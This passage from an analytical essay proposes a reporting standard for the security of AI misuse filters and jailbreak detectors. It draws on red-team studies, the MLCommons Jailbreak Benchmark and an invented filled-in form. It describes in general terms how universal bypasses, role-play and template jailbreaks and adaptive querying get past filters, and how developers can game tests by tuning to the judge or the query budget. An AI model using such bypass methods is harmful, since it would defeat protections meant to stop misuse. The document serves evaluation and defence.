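Clymer and colleagues expect attackers to share bypasses. Their red team keeps working after the model's release and may search the internet or buy bypasses on black markets, as a novice could. The company offers bounties, buys bypasses that a novice could afford, and updates its safeguards every day. In one simulation, a universal bypass suddenly became available to everyone. The risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices still needed time to carry out their plans, so a company that responded within a month would have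 acted in time.

This reply works only if the company learns of the bypass and the harm takes a long time to prepare. A private group could share a method without the red team seeing it. Some cyberattacks might take days instead of months, and Clymer and colleagues leave harms this fast as an open problem.

Costs also change as tools spread. FAR.AI's prices assume that the attacker already has its toolkit, so they leave out the work of building one. If someone released a similar toolkit, other attackers' costs would move closer to those prices. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes of searching. Companies can raise costs again by improving their safeguards, but a new version isn't always harder to break. The expert's combinations included ten universal bypasses for biology against Grok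 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, yet random search found more universal bypasses overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

Another problem with expert hours is that they depend on whom the tester hires. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable attack. A specialist who had recently broken a similar filter might take less. Clymer and colleagues keep a separate record for each red team member, which at least shows how much people differ. If five testers need 3, 10, 20, 40 and 77 hours, the average is 30 hours, but if bypasses spread freely, the filter is only as strong as the three-hour result.

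## A standard for reporting detector security

If five testers need between 3 and 77 hours to beat the same filter, its developer can truthfully publish the shortest time, the longest or the average. The developer can also omit the test and publish only a detection rate on fixed prompts. A reporting standard would limit these choices. Several groups have written guidance that could serve as a basis for such a standard, though none wrote it for detectors alone.

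### What existing guidance covers

Carlini and colleagues give the most detailed advice on attacks in their 2019 checklist for people who defend image classifiers. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in the published tests of defences that later failed. They ask for a precise threat model, adaptive attacks with all their settings, and a graph of the attacker's success against the attacker's budget. If a defence can reject inputs, they also ask for an ROC curve that shows how each threshold affects ordinary inputs.

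They also recommend releasing the code and the trained model so that other people can look for mistakes. Rebuilding a defence from its description is slow. The researchers who attacked the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

The checklist also covers how to combine several attacks. Suppose three attacks each succeed on a different 20% of goals. Their average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who tries all three achieves 60% of the goals. Carlini and colleagues therefore count an input as broken if any attack breaks it.

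They warn readers not to follow the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time didn't. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows the risk by answering the checklist only in brief notes. Its entry on the threat model says that the defence has no detector or denoiser, but doesn't state the attacker's goal or limits. The whole entry for accuracy without an attack is "We reported", so a useful form has to require the numbers themselves.

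Some detector tests are flawed even before anyone attacks the detector. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) listed ten pitfalls, looked for them in 30 papers from leading security conferences, and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% used information in training that a real detector wouldn't have had. Unsuitable threat models, unsuitable performance measures and tests confined to the laboratory each affected more than half.

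One of their experiments shows how unrepresentative data can inflate a detection rate. They trained and tested Drebin, a detector of Android malware, on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malicious apps. When both kinds came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. Drebin had partly learned to recognise the store, since a Google Play web address was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

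Arp and colleagues call adversarial testing a mandatory part of security research and recommend white-box attacks where possible. They do not prescribe performance measures, because the right ones depend on how people will use the detector.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) offer a shared vocabulary that classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. They complain that results from different papers routinely can't be compared. They want anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it, and to measure its security together with its drawbacks. If one detector stops more attacks and another flags fewer harmless prompts, neither is better overall. They deliberately don't say how much risk an organisation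 should accept.

For chat filters, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes closest to a reporting standard, and the institute supplies a template of questions with it. A summary, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what this assumes.
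2. List the safeguards, including those that keep people out of the system and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence, with outsiders either collecting it or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and show the explanation to outsiders, with a public version that may be redacted.

A developer who writes down the requirement first can't later choose one to fit the results. But static tests and red teaming both count as evidence in the third step, so a reader still has to check which of them supports the conclusion.

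### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, an organisation that develops shared AI benchmarks, has gone further and produced a common test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, chose 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. They sent the prompts to eight models with public weights, first in plain form and then disguised by known jailbreaks. A group of language models judged whether each answer violated a written standard. The main result is

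Resilience Gap = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

where NVR, the non-violating response rate, is the share of answers that don't violate the standard. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. The safe share therefore fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, which gives a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points.

Testing the same prompts with and without jailbreaks shows how much of the harm comes from the attack. Models gave unsafe answers to 16.67% of prompts about violent crime with jailbreaks and 1.56% without. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the rates were 16.05% and 14.06%. Jailbreaks therefore account for nearly all the unsafe answers about violent crime but few of those about self-harm. The rates without jailbreaks are rough, however, because with 24 prompts and eight models, 1.56% is three answers out of 192.

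The average gap describes few of the models well. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average of about zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps because they gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models detected the jailbreaks, failed to interpret the disguised requests, or gave disguised answers that the judge failed to interpret.

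An attacker can always send the plain prompt, so a model with a negative gap is no safer than its plain results suggest. An unsafe model can also have a small gap. If jailbreaks raise one model's unsafe rate from 2% to 20% and another's from 30% to 35%, the second model has the smaller gap, but attackers succeed against it more often. A report should therefore give the unsafe rates with and without jailbreaks as well as the gap. MLCommons bases its grades on the unsafe rate under attack, compared with a reference model's.

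The average success rate across all the jailbreaks, 18.65%, is too low an estimate for an attacker who can choose a method. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time, almost twice the average.

The benchmark is a static test. Maple and colleagues use only known jailbreaks that fit in one message, and nobody adjusts an attack after seeing a model's response. Like FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, it can show that a system is weak but not that it will withstand an attacker who adapts. It also tested models rather than filters, although MLCommons could run it on a complete system.

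The judge's errors add to the doubt. On answers that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, about twice the 18.65% it did flag. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge, so nobody can use these error rates to correct the main result.

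### What laboratories publish

AI companies report their own tests mainly in research papers and in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Some already disclose much of what a reader needs. For example, Cunningham and colleagues reported the queries and hours of testing for Anthropic's 2026 filter, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports computing time.

But these results are hard to compare, because one company measures effort in hours of human work and the other in GPU-hours. Important facts can also be hard to find. Anthropic, for example, disclosed universal bypasses in a footnote. Other results go out of date before anyone can use them, as when OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK AI Security Institute had beaten them.

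The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also found their reporting incomplete. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper report that the institute's summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which means uneven validity and little outside input. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades cover risk assessment in general, not detectors in particular.

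### A reporting form for detectors

A form with eleven entries would cover the main ways detector tests mislead readers. "Not tested" should be an acceptable answer for any entry, because it shows readers what is missing.

1. Version and date. The developer names the detector's version, its threshold, the model behind it and the dates of the test. MLCommons measured an average gap of 19.8 points for text models in its 2025 draft benchmark and 7.57 points in 2026. The models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed, so the fall isn't evidence that models became safer.

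2. Definition of success. The entry says whether an attack has to pass the filter, get the model to comply or get a usable answer, who decided and how often the judge is wrong. Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce some published success rates, partly because earlier studies had defined success differently.

3. False positive rate on real traffic. The threshold has to be the one used in the attack test, or a developer could combine the false positives of a lenient setting with the security of a strict one. A separate rate for people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as security professionals, shows who bears the cost. Arp and colleagues also recommend relating false alarms to how rare attacks are, so that readers can judge the workload.

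4. Access level. The entry says what the attackers could see and how much of the design they knew. A developer who relies on a secret gives results with and without it, to show how much it contributes.

5. The attackers. The entry gives their number, skill, hours and pay, who hired them and whether they may publish. A failed attack is evidence only about attackers no better than these.

6. Queries, flags and enforcement. The entry counts queries and flags separately and says whether bans were on, because a search that costs little without bans may cost an ordinary customer thousands of accounts.

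7. Static and adaptive results side by side. Both need the same definition of success. A third run, with as many tries as the adaptive attack but no feedback, separates what attackers gain by adapting from what they gain by repetition.

8. Success against budget and for each goal. One rate at 500 queries doesn't show whether success had levelled off. Results for each goal show whether failures are concentrated in one kind of harm, and a goal counts as achieved if any attack achieves it.

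9. Intervals. Small tests produce uncertain rates. Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results by hazard until they can give margins of error that also reflect the judge's mistakes, which an ordinary interval leaves out.

10. Evidence that the attack was strong. The testers run the same attack with the detector switched off and against a deliberately weakened version. If it fails there too, its failure against the real detector means little. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the length of the attack to see whether success still rises.

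11. Later changes and a retest date. If the developer has changed the detector since the test, readers need to know whether anyone has attacked the new version.

A mathematical result supports the last entry. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, frequent updates and plans for quick recovery, so that new attacks take more resources than attackers have. But the theorem doesn't predict how long a particular filter will last, so developers have to set retest dates from experience. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the draft MLCommons benchmark, lists model updates, changes in how people use the system and new classes of attack as reasons to test earlier.

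### The form filled in

The entries below describe an invented filter in front of a chatbot. All intervals are at the 95% level.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 2.3 at its default threshold, with one named chat model; 2–13 November 2026 |
| Definition of success | A usable answer to a prohibited request, with no flag before the answer was complete; two experts read every apparent success |
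| False positives | 0.5% of 20,000 harmless customer conversations (0.4% to 0.6%); 4% of 1,000 harmless security requests |
| Access level | Verdicts only; the testers knew the filter's general design |
| Attackers | Four outside specialists, ten working days each, paid by the day plus $500 for each goal achieved; free to publish after 90 days |
| Queries, flags and enforcement | 14,200 queries and 11,360 flags; bans and rate limits off |
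| Static result | 1,960 of 2,000 fixed prompts flagged (98%); 22 prompts produced a usable answer (1.1%) |
| Repetition without feedback | 9 of 50 goals within 500 queries each (18%, interval 10% to 31%) |
| Adaptive result | 31 of 50 goals within 500 queries each (62%, interval 48% to 74%) |
| Success against budget | 1 goal on the first query, 4 within 10 queries, 17 within 100, 31 within 500 |
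| Success by type of goal | Phishing 19 of 25, malware 12 of 25; full list available to reviewers |
| Strength of the attack | 47 of 50 goals within 500 queries each with the filter off; no test on a weakened filter |
| Later changes and retest | Filter retrained on 20 November; nobody has attacked the new version; next test by 1 March 2027 |

The developer could summarise this as "Our filter stops 98% of attacks, with only 0.5% false positives." Both numbers are in the form, but most readers would assume "attacks" includes repeated attempts by the same person.

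An informative summary takes four sentences: "Version 2.3 flagged 98% of 2,000 fixed attack prompts and 0.5% of harmless customer conversations. Four paid specialists, who saw only its verdicts, got usable answers to 31 of 50 prohibited requests within 500 queries each (62%, 95% interval 48% to 74%). We turned off bans during the test. We have since retrained the filter, and nobody has attacked the new version."

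The full form also shows that the filter provides some protection, because it cut the specialists' success from 47 goals to 31. Repetition alone achieved nine goals, so most of the 31 depended on feedback from the filter. Success was still rising when the test stopped, since 14 of the 31 goals took more than 100 queries. With more queries, the specialists would probably have achieved more than 62% of the goals.

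If the service banned each account after 20 flags, the same search would have used up 568 accounts, though an attacker facing bans would probably try to trigger fewer flags.

The interval from 48% to 74% assumes the goals are independent random draws from everything the operator prohibits. If one method worked on a dozen phishing requests, those successes aren't independent and the interval is too narrow. It also doesn't account for the possibility that another team would do better.

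### What to publish and what to withhold

A developer may object that publishing a completed form would help attackers, and parts of it could. Exact prompts and attack software would save an attacker most of the work of finding a successful attack, while a success rate or a query count would save very little. Results for each kind of harm fall in between, because they can reveal which product is weakest on a dangerous subject. But if the developer withholds everything, outsiders can't distinguish a strong test from a weak one.

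Maple and colleagues treated every publication decision as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. For each hazard, they asked how severe and reversible the harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers lacked information or physical materials. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect to publish only results pooled across all models. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to eventually publish results for individual models, because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

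Developers can combine openness and secrecy in several ways, and each leaves readers with something to take on trust:

| Arrangement | What it achieves | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld attack set | Attackers can't copy the test, and developers can't train on it | That the attacks were strong |
| Redacted report | The public sees the argument without the dangerous details | That the developer removed only dangerous details |
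| Controlled review | Selected outsiders see the prompts, answers and scores | That the reviewers were competent and independent |
| Independent testers | Someone other than the developer produces the evidence | That the testers had enough access and could publish bad news |

MLCommons withholds its attack set but lets approved auditors and researchers review it under controlled conditions. One of its member organisations has already reviewed the attack software. That is better than no review, but it isn't fully independent because the reviewer belongs to MLCommons.

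Good records make later review more convincing. Goel and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts, answers, times and model versions, along with a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer who publishes the hash of a secret test set before testing can later prove to a reviewer that nobody swapped the prompts.

Outside testers add little if they can't speak freely. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The companies also grade the severity of each report themselves, using rubrics participants can't see, and they have a reason to grade low. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so it has an interest in more outside testing, but it also knows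 these programmes first-hand.

Confidentiality is useful because a jailbreak that becomes public before the company fixes it could help someone build a weapon. A time limit on confidentiality would serve that purpose without silencing the tester permanently. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which doesn't pay for reports, works roughly this way. Anyone can report a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

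Gleave and Barton-Cooper eventually want an independent clearinghouse to run the whole process. It would grade reports by one public standard, alert every affected company and publish statistics on how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. Companies would have to cooperate, and some currently show little interest. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the address SpaceXAI gives for such reports and received only an automated reply.

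These arrangements protect readers best when used together. A developer can publish every number on the form, withhold the prompts and methods, and give the full record to a reviewer who is free to contradict the published figures.

### Cost and tuning to the test

The most obvious objection to the form is its cost. At $200 an hour, the invented filter's four specialists would cost $64,000 for a combined 40 working days, before bonuses. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that trying to break one's own defence is difficult and slow, and say this is why many evaluations are unreliable.

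Showing that a detector is weak takes much less work than supporting a claim that it is strong. Suppose one specialist spends two days on ten goals, at a cost of $3,200. If the specialist achieves six, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 31% to 83%, which is enough to refute a claim that the filter stops 98% of attacks by people like this specialist. If the specialist achieves none, a success rate of up to 26% remains plausible. The expense therefore falls mainly on developers who want to make strong claims. Halving the width of the interval in the invented example would take about 200 goals instead of 50.

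Several other entries take almost no effort to complete. A developer already knows the detector's version and threshold, and an operator can measure how much traffic it flags. Somebody does have to check a sample to learn how many of those flags are wrong. A volunteer who maintains an open-source scanner could complete these entries and write "not tested" in the entry for adaptive attacks.

A more serious objection is that developers will tune their detectors to whatever the form measures. They can train on a public set of prompts until the static result is nearly perfect, and they can also tune to the judge. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence uses the same language model as the test's judge and rejects every answer that the judge would classify as unsafe. That defence gets a perfect score, even if the judge misses many harmful answers.

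A filter might also learn to recognise the style of known jailbreaks instead of the harmful requests inside them. Maple and colleagues suspect that something like this may explain some of the negative gaps. A tester can check by putting harmless requests into the same templates. If the filter blocks those too, it is reacting to the template, and an attacker who uses a different one may get through. MLCommons is considering a test that separates refusals triggered by the template from refusals triggered by the harmful request.

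Adaptive tests are harder to tune for because the attackers choose their inputs after the developer has finished, but developers could still tune to the query budget. If everyone reported the attackers' success rate at 500 queries, a monitor that resisted attacks up to that point and failed soon afterwards would look excellent. Testers can prevent this by varying the budget without telling the developer and by publishing the whole curve of success rate against number of queries.

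Developers could also choose which tests to report. Suppose a company hires five teams, each with an independent 50% chance of beating its filter. There is about a 97% chance that at least one team will fail, and the company could publish only that team's result. The entry on attackers should therefore list every team that tested the version, including any whose test the company stopped early.
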